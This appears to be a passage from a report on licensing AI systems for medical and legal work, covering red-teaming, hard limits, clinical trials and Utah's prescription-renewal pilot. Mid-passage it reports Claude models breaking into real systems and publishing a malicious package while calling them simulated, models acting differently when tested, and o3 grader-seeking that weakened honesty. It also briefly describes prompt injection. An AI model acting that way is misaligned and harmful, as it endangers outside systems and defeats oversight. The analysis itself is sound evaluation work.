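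An authority could still use examinations and simulated cases now as an entry test, if it controls the conditions. It would write or commission private cases within the exact scope the applicant wants, including many where the right decision is to do nothing or to hand the case over. It would replace them regularly, because cases leak and newer models train on newer data. It would also test the product that patients or clients will use, because a score for the model alone is a score for a different version of the system. When Wu and colleagues typed some of their cases into commercial products by hand, the scores were lower in every available comparison than those obtained through the developers' programming interface (API), although the tests took place up to two months apart. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models' performance but worsened that of the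 clinical tools.

Secrecy is a limited safeguard, because some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently when they do. The cases described here also involve only honest people, such as a simulated patient who wants help and a simulated client who really is in debt.

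## Adversarial testing and tests of conduct

A system that answers questions correctly can still be unfit to practise, because some of the people and documents it deals with will mislead it. A patient may hide a side effect to keep getting a drug. A client may insist that an invoice is unpaid when the money arrived last month. Language models also take in their developer's instructions and the contents of a client's file as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts to follow. A sentence hidden in an uploaded contract can therefore act as a command to the model, though a human paralegal would only find it odd.

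Examiners try to choose typical cases so that a score reflects how the system performs in ordinary work. In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, testers try to make the system break its rules and look for the worst case they can find. They therefore produce a list of failures rather than a failure rate.

### Commissioning a test

An authority would start by writing the scope as rules that the system must never break. A prescription-renewal service, for example, might be required never to order a drug outside its permitted list, change a dose or renew one person's prescription for another, and always to hand over a patient who reports a warning sign. Testers told only to find out whether the product is "safe" will argue with the developer afterwards about what counts as a failure.

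The scope also has to specify what the testers and the system may access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. For a prescribing service, a similar accident would be a test order reaching a working pharmacy, so someone has to check that the test environment is isolated before the test begins.

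Testers can find more when they have more access. With only the public website, they see what a hostile customer sees. With the model's instructions, the surrounding code and the logs as well, they can tell why a rule failed and where else the same fault might appear. A useful example is Anthropic's agreement with METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate these incidents and a fourth found later. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. A licensing test of a narrow product might need less time, but the report should always state the hours spent and the number of attempts, because a clean result means much less after two days than after two months.

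The authority should fix a severity scale before the test, based on what the system does more than on what it writes. For prescription renewals, it could look like this:

- **Critical:** an order goes out for a forbidden drug or for the wrong person.
- **Serious:** the system renews a permitted drug although the patient has reported a danger sign.
- **Moderate:** the system gives unsafe advice in conversation, but no order goes out.
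- **Minor:** the system breaks a rule in a way that could not plausibly hurt anyone.

Testers should also record how much skill and effort it took to produce each failure. The authority should treat a serious fault that an ordinary patient could trigger by accident as more urgent than one that took a specialist three weeks to find.

The developer then fixes the faults and the testers try again. They need new cases, because a developer can easily block the exact wording in the report without fixing the underlying weakness. They also have to repeat the earlier tests, since a fix creates a new system version and may break something that used to work. A critical failure should pause the license application until the retest is complete.

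### What Utah asks for

Utah does part of this when firms apply to enter its regulatory sandbox. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps for applicants. After two rounds of written proposals, and before negotiating the agreement, the applicant must provide a product demonstration or a test environment that state officials can probe. If the product includes generative AI, the applicant must also hand over the test cases from its own red-teaming. The office also asks for the test plan and the details and desired outcome of each case.

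The list must state the right outcome for each case, which makes it harder for the applicant to explain away a bad answer later. Officials can rerun a sample to check the results, and they can see what the developer did not think of. If 280 of 300 cases concern requests for controlled drugs and only two concern patients who conceal a pregnancy, the office knows where to start its own testing. It still needs private cases of its own, as it does with examinations.

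The process has some gaps. An applicant may offer a live demonstration run by a company representative, which is a poor way to look for faults, although the office prefers an open test environment for generative AI and for products that consumers use directly. The office also generally accepts firm commitments to build some safeguards later, and testers can't probe those until they are built. The process description includes no severity scale, minimum testing time or rule about retesting after an update.

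In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that Utah is adding outside evaluators. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* state that new proposals will go through clinical and technical vetting by third parties the office has approved.

### Refusals and hard limits

An outside security firm tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026 and found weaknesses under hostile use. The state replied on its page about the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that "hard stops" prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

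There was also a dispute about which system the firm had tested. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) notes that the firm tested the public chatbot, while Utah runs the renewal tool inside its sandbox. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic says the renewal system is built differently, and the security firm's founder replies that he could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed. An authority can avoid this dispute by giving testers the version it is about to license.

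The state's reply depends on the difference between a refusal and a hard limit. A refusal is text the model generates, and it may generate something else next time, so testers can only sample its responses. Suppose that a model complies with a forbidden request once in 1,000 attempts, independently each time. A tester who tries 200 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure. Someone seeking the drug who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers do better, because they learn from each attempt and share what works.

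A hard limit is a restriction in ordinary software outside the model. The state's agreement with Doctronic, posted as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), forbids the AI to renew any drug outside an attached list of about 190. The company says that code outside the chatbot enforces the list, so even if someone persuaded the chatbot to promise another drug, no order would follow. Software engineers have checked restrictions like this for decades. They can read the few lines of code that compare an order with the list, submit every drug in a national catalogue, and confirm that only the listed ones get through. They must also confirm that no order can reach a pharmacy by another route. Once they have automated the check, they can repeat it for every new version with almost no extra work.

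A contract clause that forbids off-list renewals gives the state grounds to punish the company if one happens, but it prevents them only if software enforces it. An authority should verify that the software does so rather than accept the company's description.

Some of the other safeguards in Utah's documents are also easier to verify than others:

| Safeguard | What it relies on | How an authority can check it |
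|---|---|---|
| Drug must be on the closed list | Ordinary code | Submit every drug |
| No newer prescription in pharmacy records | A database query and a comparison | Test like other software, and measure gaps in the records |
| Photo of the bottle or label matches the patient | Image recognition | Sample |
| Complex cases go to a doctor | Largely the AI's own assessment | Sample, with cases that doctors have already judged |

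### Errors inside the permitted scope

A closed list can stop the system from ordering a forbidden drug, but not from ordering a permitted drug that is wrong for the patient. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that doctors also prescribe for anxiety. People have long confused the two names, and both drugs are on Doctronic's list, so the list would not block the order if the system misread one label as the other. Something else would have to catch the mistake, such as the comparison with pharmacy records, the AI's question about what the drug is for, or a pharmacist.

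The list is a human judgement and may be wrong. Doctronic's original list included flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause fatal disturbances in people who have had a heart attack. One of Doctronic's chief executives told MedCity News that he doubted there was much of a black market for statins, which is fair, but the list also included a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence. The state has since removed both flecainide and the headache remedy.

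In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected, as Public Citizen later did, that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered that the AI must make the same assessment and must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician. The risk then lies in the assessment, because the system won't pass on a case it fails to recognize as complex.

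The state AI office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written two weeks later, acknowledged that the system may lack relevant information about a patient. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but they may not show that a hospital stopped one of them last week. Patients may not mention new kidney disease or a recent pregnancy. The office argued that many human prescribers also renew drugs with limited information. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health records, but not require it. It conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats.

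The memorandum also proposes new safeguards, some of which could become hard limits. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it would require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90. Software can check both dates. The office describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so this proposal suggests that chlorthalidone should not have been on it. For three drugs that raise the risk of bleeding, the system would ask about bruising, blood in the urine, recent aspirin use and planned surgery, and would refer any "yes" to a physician. Code can ensure that the system asks every question and acts on every "yes", but not that the patient answers truthfully, and a patient who fears losing the drug has a reason not to.

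In legal work, too, code can enforce only some requirements. It could stop a debt-claims service from filing any claim above £10,000, or any claim without the client's recorded approval, but such rules can't establish that the client is owed the money.

An authority should therefore turn as many rules as it can into hard limits and verify them completely, so that testers can spend their time on the decisions that still depend on the model's judgement. A shorter list of permitted drugs also leaves less to go wrong. Utah's renewal pilots range from about 20 permitted drugs to about 200, and an adversarial team can examine a pilot limited to 20 far more thoroughly.

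### Taking real work for a test

Testers sample the model's judgement in invented situations, so their results are useful only if the model behaves much the same way in real ones. An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 gives reason to doubt that it does. It covers four incidents in which Claude models doing security exercises had been told they had no internet access, but did have it, and broke into real systems.

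In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, and they judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but during the task it explained them away or ignored them.

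Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, this time with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it still continued with actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route.

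Here the models treated real systems as part of an exercise and were reckless with them. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. A prescribing system that did the same might mistake an unusual patient for an invented one. That is speculative, since these were long hacking exercises run without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and the company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that the models stayed within their assigned task and did not try to conceal what they did.

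In one experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that the model must not touch anything outside its task. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when it came three steps earlier. Unlike a hard limit, a developer's instruction at the start of a consultation may also weaken as the conversation goes on, so testers should test the rules late in long conversations as well as at the beginning.

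Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tested a model on a task that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has now added such a test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to real situations.

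### Pleasing the grader

Training can also produce good test behaviour for the wrong reason. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn either to do the task well or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the two look identical whenever the grader rewards doing the task well.

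*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a blog post by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), describes a test of whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its developer's. The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. The first copy learned that graders reward one style of code and that the developer prefers another. The second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If the first copy used the first style in 80 per cent of its programs and the second copy did so in 30 per cent, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap.

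They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as training went on, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. To check the method, they tried it on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

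The effect extended to honesty. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish the job without it. In another it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded. Training can therefore produce a model that is honest mainly when it believes honesty is rewarded, and such a model would try to satisfy a licensing authority as it would any other grader. The o3 run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show that any product on sale behaves this way.

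Højmark and colleagues add that models are becoming more aware of their situation. They cite Anthropic, which looked for signs of grader awareness in the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found them in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Because that figure comes from training, it doesn't measure how likely a current model is to recognise an invented patient as a test.

A licensing authority can measure whether a system behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Testers would run the same case in two forms, one that is obviously a test and one based closely on real records. If the system breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the obvious tests and 9 per cent of the realistic ones, the first figure is a poor guide to its conduct at work. Matching rates would be mildly reassuring, though the system may have recognised both forms as tests. Testers could also pose as patients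 in the live service, much as consumer groups send undercover shoppers into pharmacies. Someone would stand ready to intercept any resulting order.

### Reading the result

One reproducible failure in an adversarial test is enough to show that the system can break the rule. The authority needs no statistics to justify refusing the application, narrowing the scope or demanding a hard limit.

A test that finds no faults is hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows what share of faults a given team would find. An authority can roughly estimate this share by hiring two teams that work separately. Suppose the first team finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so if it finds about half of all faults, there are about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, which leaves about 4 undiscovered. The true number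 is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy faults and miss the difficult ones. If neither team finds anything, the method gives no estimate.

Adversarial testing is not yet a mature method because it has no agreed procedure for professional work, no known rate of missed faults and no pass mark tied to harm. An authority can rely on it now to reject or restrict a system, but a clean report shows only that the testers found no faults in the time they had.

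## Trials with pass marks set in advance

A prospective trial tests a system on real patients or clients, under rules that the researchers write before they see any results. The rules specify the system version, who may take part, the reference standard and the pass mark. The reference standard is a more reliable way of finding the right answer, and the people who apply it must not see the system's output. Without these rules, a developer could change the software during the trial, enrol mainly easy cases, let the people applying the reference standard copy the system's answers, or set the pass mark just below the score the system had already achieved.

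For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient has a disease, researchers usually report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. A system that flags everyone has perfect sensitivity and no specificity, so neither figure means much alone. These counts come from the 2017 trial of IDx-DR, a program that looks for eye disease in people with diabetes:

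| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| System cleared the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

Sensitivity was 173 out of 198, or 87.4 per cent, and specificity was 556 out of 621, or 89.5 per cent.

### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but treatment works well if doctors find the damage early. IDx-DR analyses photographs of both retinas and reports whether the patient has "more than mild" disease and should see an eye specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to give a result without a clinician's interpretation, the first such authorisation for a diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the evidence behind that decision.

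Ten American primary-care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinal disease. The trial then ran as follows:

1. An outside firm locked the software and held the results, so the manufacturer could not reach either until the end.
2. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. If the software rejected the images, they tried again, if necessary with drops that widen the pupil.
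3. A professional photographer took a more detailed set with a different camera, along with a scan that shows swelling in the retina.
4. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded the detailed photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's answer.

The researchers had set thresholds of 85 per cent for sensitivity and 82.5 per cent for specificity. The planned analysis gave a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. The specificity differs from the raw count because the researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients and corrected for this in the analysis.

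The formal statistical test was easier to pass than those thresholds suggest, because the results only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 per cent, so the true figure could be slightly under 85. An authority that sets a pass mark should therefore specify whether the mark applies to the measured score or to the bottom of the confidence interval.

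A trial with a pass mark set in advance also needs a rule for patients who get no result. Of the 852 people with a complete reference grading, 33 (about 4 per cent) had images the software could not read even after retries, and 10 of those 33 had the disease. If the researchers had counted those 10 as misses, sensitivity would have been about 83 per cent. The product's instructions partly deal with this. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, includes a warning that a patient without a result should be retested immediately or referred. If the clinic follows the instructions, an unreadable image leads to another visit rather than a missed diagnosis.

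A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97 per cent sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten percentage points to the more detailed reference standard, the novice photographers and a less selective choice of patients. A licensing authority that had seen only the laboratory score would have expected the software to miss 3 in every 100 diseased patients, but it missed about 13.

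This example is now historical, and the software was an image classifier that couldn't hold a conversation. But it shows that the trial method can be well developed for a narrow question, with a public procedure, measured error rates and independent graders. The pass mark is the weakest part, because Abràmoff and colleagues justify it by expected enrolment and regulatory requirements and don't calculate how much sight patients would lose if the mark were lower.

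### The product in use

*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) compared IDx-DR with two retinal specialists at an eye hospital in Lausanne. Among 1,141 patients with readable images, IDx-DR missed no disease that the specialists found. It graded 102 patients as having moderate or severe disease, but the specialists found disease at that level in only 4 of them.

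In the American trial, 173 of the 238 flagged patients had the disease, a far higher share than in Lausanne. Specificity was almost the same in both, and works out at about 91 per cent in Lausanne with the cut-off at moderate disease. The shares differed because the Lausanne programme took people whose earlier examination had been clear, so very few were ill and nearly every alarm was false. Sensitivity and specificity don't measure how common a problem is, so an authority also has to ask how common it will be among the people a service will see.

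Unreadable images were a bigger problem in Europe than in the trial. In Lausanne the software rejected the images of 209 of 1,350 patients, about 15 per cent. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 63 per cent of 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital got a result. Compared with an eye doctor's examination, those results overstated the severity in 41 per cent of cases and understated it in about 5 per cent. The hospital's protocol allowed no pupil-widening drops and no second attempt after a rejection, and staff photographed some patients with a camera that the American label doesn't cover. With practice, one medical student's share of unreadable images fell from 47 per cent on the first day to zero on the fourth, but it rose to 19 per cent after a six-month break.

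None of this contradicts the 2017 result, which applied to a particular camera, a retry procedure and recently trained staff. A licence based on such a trial would have to include those conditions in the scope of practice.

Later autonomous devices have gone through similar trials. LumineticsGo, the same manufacturer's handheld successor to IDx-DR, takes one picture of each eye with a cheaper camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that it had a sensitivity of 81.5 per cent and a specificity of 82.2 per cent, and gave a result for 95.8 per cent of patients. Both accuracy figures are below the thresholds set for IDx-DR, although a cheaper device may find more disease overall if more clinics can use it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective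 studies of another company's device, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients.

Authorisation has not led to wide use of AI screening for diabetic eye disease. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an American analysis in which fewer than 5 per cent of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Where clinics offer it, its main benefit may be that more patients get examined. A speaker quoted in the *Report of the 2023 Mary Tyler Moore Vision Initiative Workshop* said that on-the-spot AI examinations had raised screening among young people with diabetes from 49 to 95 per cent.

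### Language models that advise clinicians

The largest trials of general-purpose language models in real patient care have tested models that advise clinicians. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. An OpenAI model checks what the clinician enters and shows a green, yellow or red signal with comments, which the clinician can ignore.

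*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), by a team from Penda and OpenAI, compared almost 40,000 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had access to the tool. The physicians assessed recorded decisions, so these results do not show whether patients recovered any better.

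*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and telephoned them after 3 and 14 days. Family physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient had come back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

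Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool but was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans as better. The tool would therefore have met a pass mark based on those ratings, but not one that required a significant fall in treatment failures.

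The trial also shows why such results don't transfer to a system acting alone. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, and the panel thought their decision to follow or ignore it was justified in just 284. The trial can't show whether AI Consult would have done better without the clinicians, because they ignored so much good advice, or worse, because nobody would have stopped the bad advice.

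Another weakness is that reviewers usually judge care from the notes alone. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed this at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also used laboratory tests for common conditions. Examinations and tests provide a better reference standard than notes, since a well-written record can describe the wrong illness.

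### Language models that deal with patients

Fewer trials have let a language model deal with patients directly. AMIE, a conversational system from Google, had done well with actors playing patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients at a primary-care clinic in Boston. Each patient had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript.

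A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of clinical harm, but no conversation had to be stopped. On three occasions the physician spoke to the patient about something in the conversation, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 per cent of the 98 cases analysed, and its first choice was right in 56 per cent. Evaluators who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's management plans about as safe and appropriate as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. Neither the patients nor their clinicians received AMIE's plans.

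These results are encouraging for a feasibility study, but they are not enough for a licence. The study had no comparison group, and the clinic excluded emergencies, pregnancy and mental-health complaints. The reference standard was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on clinical judgement because no diagnostic test confirmed it. The clinicians who saw these patients had been sent AMIE's suggestions. If AMIE influenced a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers would have counted the resulting agreement as a success for AMIE.

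Google announced a larger test in February 2026. The study, run with the American healthcare provider Included Health, is a randomised comparison with standard practice (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* later described it as ongoing.

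Dartmouth College's therapy chatbot, Therabot, went further because the conversation was the treatment. Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned them to the chatbot or a waiting list, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the chatbot reduced symptoms more than waiting did in all three groups.

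The widely repeated figure of a 51 per cent fall in depression symptoms, in Landes's *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study*, covers only the people who used Therabot. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by about 6 points among users and about 3 among people on the waiting list, so roughly half of the improvement might have happened anyway. A waiting list is also a low standard for a professional licence, because outperforming it shows that the chatbot is better than nothing but not that it is as good as a therapist. Therabot did not work entirely alone, since staff reviewed its messages after it had sent them and contacted participants when they saw a problem.

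### Why a whole role is harder to test

In the IDx-DR trial, the system had to answer one question with two possible answers, and experts had an established scale for deciding which was right. A primary-care service has to answer hundreds of questions, many with several defensible answers. Two good doctors may order different tests for the same tired patient, who may recover without either test. Agweyu and colleagues write that the best main outcome for judging a general-purpose tool in such a broad field is still an open question.

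Testing each task separately quickly becomes impractical. Doctronic's original agreement in Utah covered about 190 drugs. Running a trial as large as IDx-DR's for each drug would require about 171,000 patients in total, and the trials would still provide little evidence about people who take several of those drugs together.

Serious harm is also so rare that an ordinary trial can miss it. The Kenyan trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths, and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference between the groups is not evidence that they were equally safe. Simulations run after the first results suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events.

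Another problem with long trials is that developers replace their models. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time the results appeared in 2026. The Boston team changed AMIE's underlying model after 50 conversations because replies had become slow, so their study tested two versions of the system on about 50 patients each.

IDx-DR's manufacturer obtained clearance for a later version in 2022 by running it on data from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. Stored photographs can be reused this way because they are the same whichever version analyses them. A stored conversation is less useful for testing a new model, which might have asked questions the patient never answered.

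An authority can still use the method on narrow decisions within the role. For prescription renewals, it could test whether the system hands over the patients who need a doctor. A panel of physicians with access to full medical records would supply the reference standard. If 50 of 1,000 patients need a doctor and the system hands over 45 of them, along with 95 of the others, its sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, and five people get a renewal that a doctor should have reviewed first. The authority should decide before the trial begins whether five would be acceptable for those drugs.

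### Law and finance

The better-known experiments in law, unlike the IDx-DR trial, measure how well AI assists a person. In 2025 Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete six realistic legal tasks, with AI tools assigned at random, and found that the tools generally improved the students' speed and the quality of their work. The Kenyan trial also measured assistance, but this experiment used invented tasks and involved no clients.

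A trial of a legal service acting alone would need a reference standard, and court results are a poor one. Most disputes settle, judgments can take months, and a sound claim may fail because a witness doesn't appear. Financial advice has a similar problem, since market conditions in a given year can make suitable advice lose money or reckless advice profitable.

Narrower questions are more promising. A solicitors' regulator could test the system on several hundred real debt claims instead of a simulated case with invented invoices. Litigators who see the full file but not the system's answers could decide which claims are sound. The regulator could set the pass mark in advance, as the FDA's reviewers expected for IDx-DR. If the system's output went only to the researchers, the trial would not expose any client to a wrong filing.

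### The FDA's position on generative AI

The FDA has treated advice and autonomous action differently. In January 2026 it loosened its oversight of software that supports clinicians. The National Law Review gives the example of a tool that recommends one specific antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The agency would now leave such a tool alone if it met the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that one of these is whether the software supports a professional's judgement instead of replacing or directing it. A system that diagnoses or prescribes by itself therefore cannot rely on this exemption.

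Developers can still seek authorisation for such a system as a device, as happened with UpDoc for adjusting insulin doses within a clinician's limits. The FDA is still working out what evidence to require for broader generative systems. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper and invited comments until 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency had not previously set out a comprehensive approach. The discussion paper is not guidance and changes no policy, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do what it describes.

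The agency accepts that the kind of testing used for IDx-DR may not work for these products. It writes that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical", as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency suggests grading each function by its clinical significance and by how independently it acts, up to fully autonomous action. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that developers would then go through a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on a doctor's training, with benchmarks followed by "clinical confirmation". Monitoring would continue after the product went on sale and might have to cover the underlying model as well as the product built on it.

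Model developers could also give the FDA confidential information for device makers to refer to in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), submitting this information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The FDA asked whether systems need extra evaluation if they take several steps by themselves, use outside tools or leave less room for human review.

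Much depends on whether clinical confirmation comes to mean a trial as strict as IDx-DR's, with a locked version and an outside reference standard, or something closer to the AMIE study, which had 100 patients and no comparison group. A licensing authority can rely on an existing FDA authorisation as evidence for the function, version and conditions the FDA reviewed, but it would need its own evidence for anything else the system does.

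## Supervised practice: Utah's prescription pilot

Trainee doctors treat real patients while qualified colleagues check their decisions, and the trainees gain independence as their record builds up. Supervised practice applies the same method to an AI system. The reviewers' verdicts protect patients and also serve as the system's test results. This costs less than a trial like IDx-DR's, which needed a separate panel of experts, but the results depend on the reviewers' judgement and the information they have.

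The fullest public example is Utah's agreement with Doctronic. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the country's first state-approved programme that lets an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals.

### What the state waived

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, for 12 months. It does not give the AI a licence. Instead, the Division promises not to enforce certain rules as long as the company keeps to its proposal:

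- The AI may authorise a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's verified prescription, and the Division will not treat this as unlicensed practice.
- The AI counts as meeting some of the state's telehealth rules, such as those on taking a patient's history, if it follows the steps in the proposal.
- A doctor who is only the named prescriber on these renewals, and has no direct contact with patients or other providers, will not face discipline for that role.

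Every order goes out under a doctor's name, but in the signed agreement the Division promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against someone who only lends a name to the renewals. That promise is hard to reconcile with the FAQ from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which assures patients that a licensed clinician is still responsible for their care and that the licensing standards for that clinician are "untouched". Patients can still sue, and the company must either insure itself or carry malpractice cover that includes the AI.

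The waiver covers state law only. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not say whether they had sought FDA permission. Some experts believe the company is doing work that the FDA is supposed to oversee.

Bressman (2026) called the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), he later told the Associated Press that giving a medical licence to something non-human had crossed a threshold, whatever people called it. The state says it is studying one use of one product for a limited period, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

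### From request to pharmacy

The agreement restricts the AI to 192 listed medicines, two of which the state later removed. They range from vitamin C and melatonin to antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and drugs for heart failure. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new medicine or change a dose. The patient pays $4, and the request goes through these steps:

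1. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient uploads a photograph of the bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name to the verified identity and reads the drug and dose. If it can't do this, it ends the request and gives an email address for technical support.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription, for example with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
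4. The AI interviews the patient.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either approves the renewal or escalates the case, meaning that it hands it to a physician.

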